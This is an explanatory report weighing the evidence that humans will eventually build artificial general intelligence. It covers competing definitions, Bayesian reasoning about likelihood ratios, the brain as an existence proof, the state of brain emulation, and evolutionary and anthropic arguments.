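# What counts as evidence that humans will eventually build artificial general intelligence

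## The claim and how evidence can bear on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a translation tool, which does one thing well. Many AI researchers, philosophers and company heads believe that humans will eventually build AGI. They cite several kinds of evidence: the human brain, how it evolved, trends in computing, the record of AI research since the 1950s, the performance of present systems, expert opinion, and the rewards for succeeding. Doubters reply that AGI is impossible, that it is possible but beyond human engineers, or that people will stop short of building it.

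The claim carries no date. That makes it easier to defend than the forecasts that fill the news, and harder to test.

### What AGI means

People use the term for different things, and the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks that require being human, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The definition sets a very high bar, because machines miss it if human workers can match them on quality or cost in even one of the remaining tasks.

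OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a lower bar in its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition even if humans still matched or beat it at a good deal of paid work and at everything nobody pays for. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission around AGI without defining the term.

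In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of a score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The paper warns that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory would have a kind of amnesia. In August 2026 the definition's web page still listed only those two models, so its 57% score is for a 2025 system.

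A system that did most office work better than the staff but forgot every client overnight could reasonably be called AGI under OpenAI's wording, if office work makes up most economically valuable work. It would fail the ten-ability test and fall far short of HLMI. A second system might equal an educated adult on all ten abilities but cost ten times a salary to run and have no hands. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, since they deliberately leave out physical skill and economic value. They point out that an iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. The second system would be too expensive to count as HLMI, and it would probably fail OpenAI's test too, because matching an educated adult is far from outperforming working accountants at accountancy.

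Whether a system counts as AGI depends largely on wording that readers overlook. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds three unstated choices in a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, similarly object that the companies' definitions don't specify whether the human in the comparison is the best at the task, average, or picked at random. Aguilera Briones also took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration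 than as a measurement.

Even a single label, such as HLMI, can have different meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, also asked experts about HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, uses the "every task" meaning in its summary and the "most professions" meaning in its chapter on definitions. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for even odds was about seventy years later. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, Musser answered in *AI labs are claiming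 “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions but still hasn't by others.

From here on, unless otherwise noted, AGI means the broad version given at the start, that is, human level or above across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition sets no condition on price or manual skill, and it doesn't specify which humans are the standard. That vagueness is a serious fault when forecasting a year. It matters less when asking whether AGI will ever exist, because anyone who thinks machines will reach the level of the typical adult but stop for good just short of the specialist needs a reason why progress should end there.

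### Possible, achievable, built

"Humans will eventually build AGI" combines three claims: that AGI is possible (physics allows it), that it is achievable (humans can find a way to make it), and that someone will make it.

Something can be physically possible without being achievable. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that also works on the surveys, illustrates this well with Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of water that went over the falls in the last ten minutes is physically possible, since it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Nobody can specify where each bit of water should go, and even if they could, the smallest error would grow until the copy no longer looked like the original. AI Impacts thinks that neither obstacle applies to intelligence, and concludes that possibility strongly suggests achievability.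 That seems right, since an engineer who wants a thinking machine does not need to copy a particular brain down to the molecule, only to build one of a presumably large class of systems that think well enough. But the argument rests on the lack of a known obstacle, and there could still be an unknown one.

The three claims combine by multiplication:

P(built) = P(possible) × P(achievable given possible) × P(built given achievable)

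This is the chain rule of probability. It takes this simple form because each claim presupposes the one before it. Humans cannot build what they cannot find a way to build, and they cannot find a way to build what physics forbids. Someone who gives the three factors 99%, 90% and 90% ends up with a total of about 80%, while someone who is fairly confident of each, at 80%, ends up with only 51%. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so more evidence that AGI is possible will not persuade someone who mainly doubts that humans would choose to build it.

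Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim. The human brain bears mainly on possibility, since it is a physical object that already does the things AGI would have to do. Evolution bears mostly on achievability, because the difficulty of its blind search for intelligence gives some hint of how hard the engineering would be. Trends in computing, the record of AI research and the results of present systems also bear on achievability, but if a present system already meets the definition of AGI, all three probabilities become 1. Arguments against AGI challenge its possibility when they appeal to physics or logic, and its achievability when they appeal to the limits of human engineers or their methods.

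Whether people will build AGI if they can depends on what they stand to gain and on defeaters. A defeater is an event, such as a catastrophe or a lasting ban, that stops people from building AGI even though they could. AI Impacts expects large incentives to build it but calls that step "relatively uncertain", because legal or social penalties could cancel the profits.

The standard question in expert surveys covers only two of the three factors in the product, possibility and achievability. Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Estimating the probability that someone actually builds AGI still requires multiplying the survey answer by the remaining factor.

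In this report, AGI counts as built when the capability first exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish that moment, which would probably occur inside the company that developed it, from the capability's deployment in common products and its visible effects on society. They note that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Little change in the labour market is therefore weak evidence that nobody has built AGI.

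### How much an observation should count

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It tells a person how far to move from the prior, the probability that she gave the claim before the observation came in. The sum is easiest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

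Suppose someone thinks AGI is as likely as not to be achievable, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then observes something five times as likely if AGI is achievable as if it is not. Her odds become 5 to 1, or about 83%. The same observation would move a more sceptical person from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, to odds of 5 to 19, or about 21%. Both have responded correctly, and they still disagree. An observation that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change neither person's estimate, however striking it is.

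Company announcements about AGI are weak evidence about the technology because financial and contractual incentives can shape them. OpenAI raises capital on the promise of AGI, as Aguilera Briones notes, so it has reason to say AGI is near whether or not it is. A company can also have reason to delay declaring AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in which such a declaration has contractual consequences, and they suspect that this kind of threshold rewards postponement.

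By the same arithmetic, anyone who would count an observation as evidence that AGI is achievable has to count its absence as evidence against that claim. Say the observation had a 50% chance of turning up if AGI is achievable and a 10% chance if it is not. Seeing it is then five times as likely if AGI is achievable. The chance of not seeing it is 50% if AGI is achievable and 90% if it is not, so its absence lowers even odds to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

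The likelihood ratio depends on numbers that nobody can look up, such as how well a chatbot would do on a law exam in a world where AGI is unachievable. Two careful people could give figures that differ by a factor of ten. Estimating the ratio is still useful because it requires asking whether the same result would have occurred even if AGI were unachievable, a question enthusiasts tend to skip.

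### "Eventually" and "by 2040"

The claim that humans will eventually build AGI has no deadline, so there is no set date on which to judge it. A flat prediction of AGI by 2040, by contrast, will be right or wrong on the first day of 2041. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) argues more cautiously for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, but even that claim has a date when its defenders must reassess it.

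Predicted dates for AGI have often passed without it. Sarma and colleagues report a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters placed AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction, though the dataset is small. Repeated misses are good evidence that people are bad at predicting dates. How much they count against AGI ever arriving depends on how strongly the believer expected it by the predicted date. Suppose someone gives an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that AGI will eventually arrive, and thinks that if it does, there is a 50% chance it will arrive by 2040. If 2040 passes without AGI, her odds should halve to 2 to 1, or 67%, because that outcome had a 50% probability if AGI will eventually arrive and a 100% probability if it never will. A more cautious believer who also started at 80%, but thought an eventual AGI had only a 5% chance of arriving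 by 2040, should drop to 79%.

No single missed prediction refutes the claim, and believers who keep their dates vague barely have to lower their confidence after each miss. This is a weakness, so people who hold that AGI will come eventually should say what else would make them less confident. Their confidence could reasonably fall if thought turned out to depend on a physical process in the brain that no practical machine can reproduce, if computing and spending kept growing for a few decades without better results, or if some ability stayed at the bottom of the scale through many generations of systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which proves little over a span of only two years, but the same score in 2050 would be hard to dismiss.

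Unlimited time also does not by itself make AGI nearly certain, because something could permanently stop the effort first. If the chance of success were 1% every year, it would add up to 63% over a century and over 99% over five centuries. But if there were also a 0.5% chance each year that something permanently stopped the effort, the chance of ever building AGI would be only about two in three. These figures are made up, and real risks do not hold steady for centuries, but they show that anyone who expects AGI eventually still needs a view on how likely catastrophes and bans are to prevent it.

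### Evidence with a common cause

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one observation to help predict the other. Two independent observations with a ratio of five each take even odds to 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If the second observation follows automatically from the first, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 83% that the first one gives. Treating the two as independent would then cut the remaining doubt to less than a quarter of what it should be.

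Test scores are easy to overcount as evidence for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that a variety of AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing developers used for training. A dozen rising scores may therefore all reflect the same fact, that training runs got bigger. The repetition makes it less likely that any one result was a fluke, but it does not give twelve separate reasons to expect AGI.

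Forecasts have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing trends as independent methods, so they take the shared drift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal, though they grant that all the methods have serious limits. This gives the agreement too much weight, because by their own account prediction markets often move after major model releases, and a few influential forecasting models shape expectations across research, industry and government. Forecasters who watch the same releases and read the same models will tend to move together, whether or not they are right. Investment isn't independent of the forecasts either, because investors read them and fund the systems that forecasters watch next.

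The human brain is outside that loop because it existed before the first computer and did not result from any training run or funding round.

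## The human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible

Human brains are physical objects that reason, learn, plan and use language, so physics must allow physical objects that do these things. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an example already exists. It makes a strong case that AGI is possible, but a weaker case that human engineers can build it, because brains grow without anyone designing them.

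### What the brain proves

AI Impacts spells out the argument for superhuman AI, by which it means a set of AI systems that together match humans at virtually every task and substantially beat them at some. Its main steps are:

1. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are close to the limit of possible intelligence.
3. Machines would have some built-in advantages over brains.
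4. Physics therefore very probably allows systems more capable than humans.
5. If physics allows such systems, humans can probably make them, unless some particular obstacle gets in the way.

AGI only has to match humans, so the case for it can go straight from step 1 to step 5.

No single brain can do everything that people do, which is a problem for step 1. AI Impacts raises the possibility that one brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. If so, a machine that could take up any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more. AI Impacts therefore bases the proof on the human population. Together, human brains can do any task as well as the person who is best at it, and getting one more task done means paying for one worker's labour rather than supporting the whole population.

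How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the abilities of a well-educated adult as their standard, and a single graduate is enough to prove that those abilities are physically possible. HLMI is harder to prove possible because it has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Human brains, however many there are, don't show that anything can do this, so the argument needs steps 2 to 4.

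The support for those steps is mostly about hardware. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres per second, and light travels at 300 million. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and food has to supply the brain's energy, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Faster parts don't guarantee better thinking, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it has seen no careful account of how much room there is for improvement above the human level. There is none in noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of possible intelligence were the same as the limit set by the size of the birth canal.

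### Running a brain on a computer

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers goes further and uses the brain to argue that people will actually create human-level AI. His "emulation argument" has three premises and a conclusion:

- The human brain is a machine.
- Humans will be able to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

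Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as the average human, and he allows "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as any complex system whose parts interact according to laws, which seems to be true of every organ in the body. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. This route is attractive because someone could copy a brain without a theory of why it produces intelligence.

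Critics have attacked every premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accepted that a copy might behave like a person but denied that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers thinks they are all wrong, but he also offers replies that don't depend on refuting them. He answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine that produced superhuman work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He answers Penrose by pointing out that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a device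 that uses it too.

If Penrose were right, the brain would still show that AGI is possible, but engineers would have to find and master a physical process that nobody has yet identified. Faster chips or bigger training runs might bring them no closer, and much of the other evidence for AGI would lose its force.

Some people believe that the brain is not wholly mechanical because something non-physical helps control it. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Someone who gives a 3% chance to the view that the brain is not wholly mechanical, and has no other doubts about physics, should still put the probability that AGI is possible at 97% or more.

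Chalmers supports his second premise by claiming that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes arbitrarily closely. The best-known claim of this sort is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise account of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, and Turing showed that one general-purpose machine could do all such calculations. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind. An ordinary computer can only approximate a quantum system. It can do so as closely as its user likes, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

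This principle would extend the existence proof from brains to computers. A brain by itself proves only that living tissue can think, so a sceptic could still insist that silicon never will. If the principle is true, some program would make a large enough general-purpose computer respond as a brain does. But the principle is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and Penrose's view contradicts it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, also reject the step from brains to simulations. Even if the principle is true, it sets no limit on how much time or memory the computer would need, so simulating every molecule in a brain might be possible in theory but never practical.

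### From possible to achievable

A program can exist and still be practically impossible to find. AI Impacts gives the example of reversing a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a scrambled string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Computing the string from the file takes a fraction of a second. But with a good hash function, the only known way to find a file that produces a given string is to guess, which would take roughly 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. Anyone who receives the string from a friend knows that a matching file exists, since the friend must have had one, but knowing this doesn't help them find it.

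Reproducing intelligence seems to require less exactness than reproducing AI Impacts' other example, the water at Niagara Falls, where only one pattern of water will do. Nearly all human brains can learn a language, though no two have the same wiring. A brain also grows without an exact blueprint. Human DNA has about three billion letters of two bits each, or less than one gigabyte, while a brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, the junctions between neurons. That is far less than one bit for every ten thousand synapses, so DNA can't list them individually. General rules of growth, together with experience, must determine most of the wiring. Those rules need a living cell to carry them out, so the full recipe is longer than the DNA alone, but it clearly allows a great deal of variation.

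The hash function is a more worrying comparison, because nobody knows how to write down a specification of intelligence either. But a hash is hard to reverse because a near miss looks exactly like a wild guess, so a searcher can't tell whether she is getting closer. People trying to build intelligence do get that feedback. A program that reasons slightly better than the last one gets slightly better results, and its makers can keep the change and try another. Animals also come in many grades of ability, which suggests that evolution didn't have to find human intelligence in one lucky leap. The comparison seems to leave at most one worry, which is that even a search with feedback can get stuck if every small change makes the best system so far worse and only a large, unguessable one would improve it.

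Humans already create human-level intelligence, in a sense, by having children. AI Impacts mentions this and rightly gives it little weight. Parents start a process that they didn't design and mostly don't understand, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could build a different kind of mind on purpose.

### Aircraft and artificial cells

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people eventually built machines that fly faster and carry far more. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on brain emulation, notes that aeroplanes do this with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscles. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with chess, where the computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very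 different way from Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. If some feature of the brain turns out to be too hard to copy, a machine may be able to do the same work without it.

Supporters of the flight precedent tend to overlook that aeroplanes match birds only at flying. No aircraft can perch on a twig, live on seeds and reproduce. Deep Blue, similarly, could only play chess. Both machines show that engineers can equal a particular natural ability by other means, but neither is an example of a machine with nearly all human abilities at once, which is what "general" means in AGI.

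The living cell is a less encouraging precedent. Cells have existed for more than three billion years, but biologists have spent decades trying to build one from non-living parts and still haven't succeeded. They came closer in July 2026, when Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and her team announced SpudCell, a membrane-bound bag of molecules that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Quanta Magazine reported in *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) that SpudCell is not alive by any definition. It can't survive without a constant supply of food and ribosomes, the machinery that makes proteins, and it has no defences.

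Hunt (2026) reports Adamala's figures for SpudCell in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*. SpudCell consists of 150 to 200 molecules, while a natural cell has millions if not billions. It lasts about five generations, each taking roughly twelve hours, compared with half an hour for the bacterium E. coli. The team released its paper before any journal had reviewed it. Robinson, a researcher in the field who has since joined Adamala's research coalition, told Science News that "we're quite far from a working synthetic cell" (*No, SpudCells aren’t alive*).

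Robinson also explained that other groups already had membranes that could divide and DNA that could replicate inside an artificial cell, but nobody had linked the two so that the DNA controlled growth and division. This gives some reason to doubt that AGI will follow quickly once machines have each of the separate abilities, since putting the parts together was a hard problem of its own. In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic about AGI, because a synthetic cell has to keep itself alive, and so has to solve many of a real cell's problems, while an AGI only has to produce the results and can run on an external power supply.

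SpudCell also has some bearing on whether organisms are machines. Adamala, in the University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, says it proves that growth and replication "do not need a mysterious magical spark". People once believed that physical parts could not account for life, as some now believe about thought. SpudCell therefore makes the first premise of Chalmers's argument a little more likely. It is also a reason for caution about the second, because decades can pass between knowing that something is possible and being able to make it.

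### How far brain emulation has come

The most direct way to use the brain as an existence proof is to copy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to do so. It distinguishes simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from emulation, which produces the same outputs through the same internal causes. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, would probably make up a memory. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

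Researchers published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still have not produced a faithful copy of its 302-neuron nervous system. They have since mapped about ten individual worms completely, and simulated worms in simulated bodies now reproduce basic behaviours. However, the best recordings of living worms cover only about half of the neurons, and no model of a worm or any other animal does well on all ten features that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate such models.

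The fruit fly is the largest adult animal whose brain has been completely mapped. In 2024 researchers finished the wiring diagram of a whole fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to build a model. According to Asimov Press, the group fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming. That is impressive for a model built mainly from a wiring diagram, though it covers only a small part of what flies do and leaves out behaviors such as courtship and learning.

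Later claims about flies need some care. Eon Systems, a startup, said in 2026 that it had connected such a brain model to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from the 2024 work, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In September, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. The map has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the demonstrations' code where he could find it. He wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat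 Saber demonstration admitted that it had overlearned a single track and hardly used its visual input.

Mapping a whole mammal brain is much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue, from 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

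Brain simulations are far larger than existing maps of brain wiring. In late 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. No complete map of the mouse cortex exists, so the model's wiring can't have come from one. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Asimov Press reports that the run covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain.

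Runs like these show that computers can handle a network of the right size, but they are not evidence that anyone has copied a brain. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex made this distinction when a German team prepared a network as large as the human cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes him as saying "We can't make simulations of the brain", even at its full size. The distinction also applies to the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The scanners measure things like blood flow, and Zanichelli and colleagues say non-invasive methods of this kind can't pick out single neurons. Such a model may predict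 brain activity well, but by their definition it would be a simulation.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect to which. Researchers usually make one by slicing a preserved brain into very thin sections and photographing them with an electron microscope. The images give little direct information about which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors the receiving neuron has, or how the channels that carry electric current are distributed. These details determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires, so two brains with identical connectomes could behave quite differently.

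Neurons also respond to hundreds of hormones and other chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them. Nobody knows how much of this signaling, or of the glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), a faithful copy would need to include. A map also records a dead brain at a single moment, so it doesn't show how a living brain rewires itself as it learns.

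Recording living brains would supply some of the missing information, but more than one model can often fit the same recordings. To tell the models apart, researchers must switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. They rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Larger brains are even harder to study because physical limits may cap how many neurons researchers can record at once. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report's findings, concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. According to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* in The Brighter Side of News, a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reaches a similar view about copying a particular person's brain.

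Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion if the price holds for mammalian neurons, which are large and laborious to check. Asimov Press expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls it "a matter of when, not if". These two opinions are not fully independent, because the Allen Institute was presenting a report that one of its own scientists helped to write. People who work on brain emulation are also more likely than most to believe in it.

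Emulation is best thought of as a fallback route to AGI. Slow progress on it is only weak evidence against AGI, since language models already write and converse without copying anyone's brain. If every other method stalled, copying a brain would still offer a way forward that needs no theory of intelligence. Its practicality depends on how much detail a copy needs. The remaining work is mostly expensive measurement if neurons, synapses and a modest list of molecules are enough, but the job may never be practical if a copy has to track the chemistry inside every cell. According to the summary, a project to emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost an estimated low hundreds of millions of dollars and could succeed within the decade. This project would reveal more about the level of detail required than another human-sized network with guessed wiring, because researchers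 could check the copy against a living fly.

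## What evolution shows about the difficulty of intelligence

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan. Mutations change organisms at random, natural selection keeps the changes that help them leave offspring, and after about four billion years this process had produced people. Supporters of the AGI claim argue that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do the same much faster. If they are right, evolution gives us reason to think humans can achieve AGI, while the brain alone suggests only that it is possible. The argument has a weakness, because anyone who considers it must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was.

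### From blind search to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in 1976. He pointed out that evolution had produced several examples of intelligence, and compared them to the birds, bats and insects that flew before people did. Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If it did, humans can produce AI before long.
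- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports the second premise by noting that evolution needed no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should work faster. He also suggests adding that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes supernatural help and extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise easier to defend but the first easier to doubt, because although hardly any scientist denies that evolution produced human intelligence, whether it needed extraordinary luck is an open question.

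Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify two assumptions in the argument that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. The first is that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, and the second is that engineers will not find it extremely difficult to produce what evolution produced fairly easily.

In a set of slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman defends the assumption about engineers by treating evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it can only try small changes to what already exists. People have less time and fewer resources, but theories and foresight let them achieve supersonic flight and nuclear fission. The bound is not strict, since evolution also produced the living cell, which biologists still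 cannot build from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom accept that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, and add that someone with enough of that optimism would not need the argument.

### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

A deeper problem with the assumption about evolution is that all beings who study their own origins will find that evolution produced them, however rarely it produces intelligence. This holds under both of the hypotheses that Shulman and Bostrom contrast. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so scarce that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings.

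The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can only make observations where people exist. Whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, the probability that people will find it evolved on their own planet is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the finding favours neither hypothesis.

Shulman illustrates the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, people would expect to find none on Earth, so the existence of bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't. The fact that intelligence also evolved on Earth doesn't show that it is about as hard to evolve as sonar, because people could have found themselves on a planet without sonar but not on one without intelligence.

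Whether human existence is evidence against Hard Intelligence depends partly on the size of the universe. If intelligence arose on only one planet in 10^1000, a small universe would probably contain no intelligent beings, so the fact that humans exist would be evidence that intelligence is not that rare. But a large enough universe would contain intelligent beings somewhere even under Hard Intelligence, and the answer then depends on what people may infer from their own existence.

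### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom examine the two leading rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is added to SSA, people should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are many observers.

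Two imaginary universes show how much the choice matters. Each has a million planets with life. Intelligence evolves on 100,000 of them in the first universe, Common, and on exactly one in the second, Rare. Every civilisation has the same number of people, and someone who knows all this starts out thinking she is equally likely to be in either universe.

She then learns that intelligence evolved on her planet. Under SSA, she asks what share of observers in each universe would learn the same. The answer is all of them in both, so her odds stay where they were:

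odds of Common to Rare under SSA = 1/1 × 100%/100% = 1 to 1

Under SIA, she also multiplies the odds by the number of observers in her situation, and Common has 100,000 times as many:

odds of Common to Rare under SIA = 1/1 × 100,000/1 = 100,000 to 1

By SSA she is still at 50%, and by SIA she is at 99.999%.

Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random number from the phone book if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should suspect tails. The analogy is imperfect because a person who isn't called still exists and can notice that no call came, whereas nobody exists before birth to observe whether a universe will include them. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether this difference matters.

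SIA also has consequences that are hard to accept. Under Hard Intelligence there are 10^1000 times fewer planets with observers, so a follower of SIA would reject Hard Intelligence despite almost any evidence for it. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, she should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. She would also have to be certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like her, provided she had given that idea any chance at all beforehand. And she would have been almost sure that intelligence evolves easily before studying any biology, so the history of life on Earth would add very little support to her conclusion.

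The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers are in the same situation as humans, who arrived late on an old planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly and almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that situation. SIA therefore points to intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but usually takes billions of years.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the fact that humans evolved is very strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, while under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) it is not evidence either way. Anyone who finds SIA too extravagant needs evidence from facts about evolution that observers were not bound to find.

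### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Intelligent beings will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they may not find clever animals on other branches of the family tree. Convergent evolution, in which a trait evolves separately in different groups, therefore provides evidence that is largely free of the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, and both figures seem equally likely. Observers who then find echolocation on their planet should consider the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure, even under SSA.

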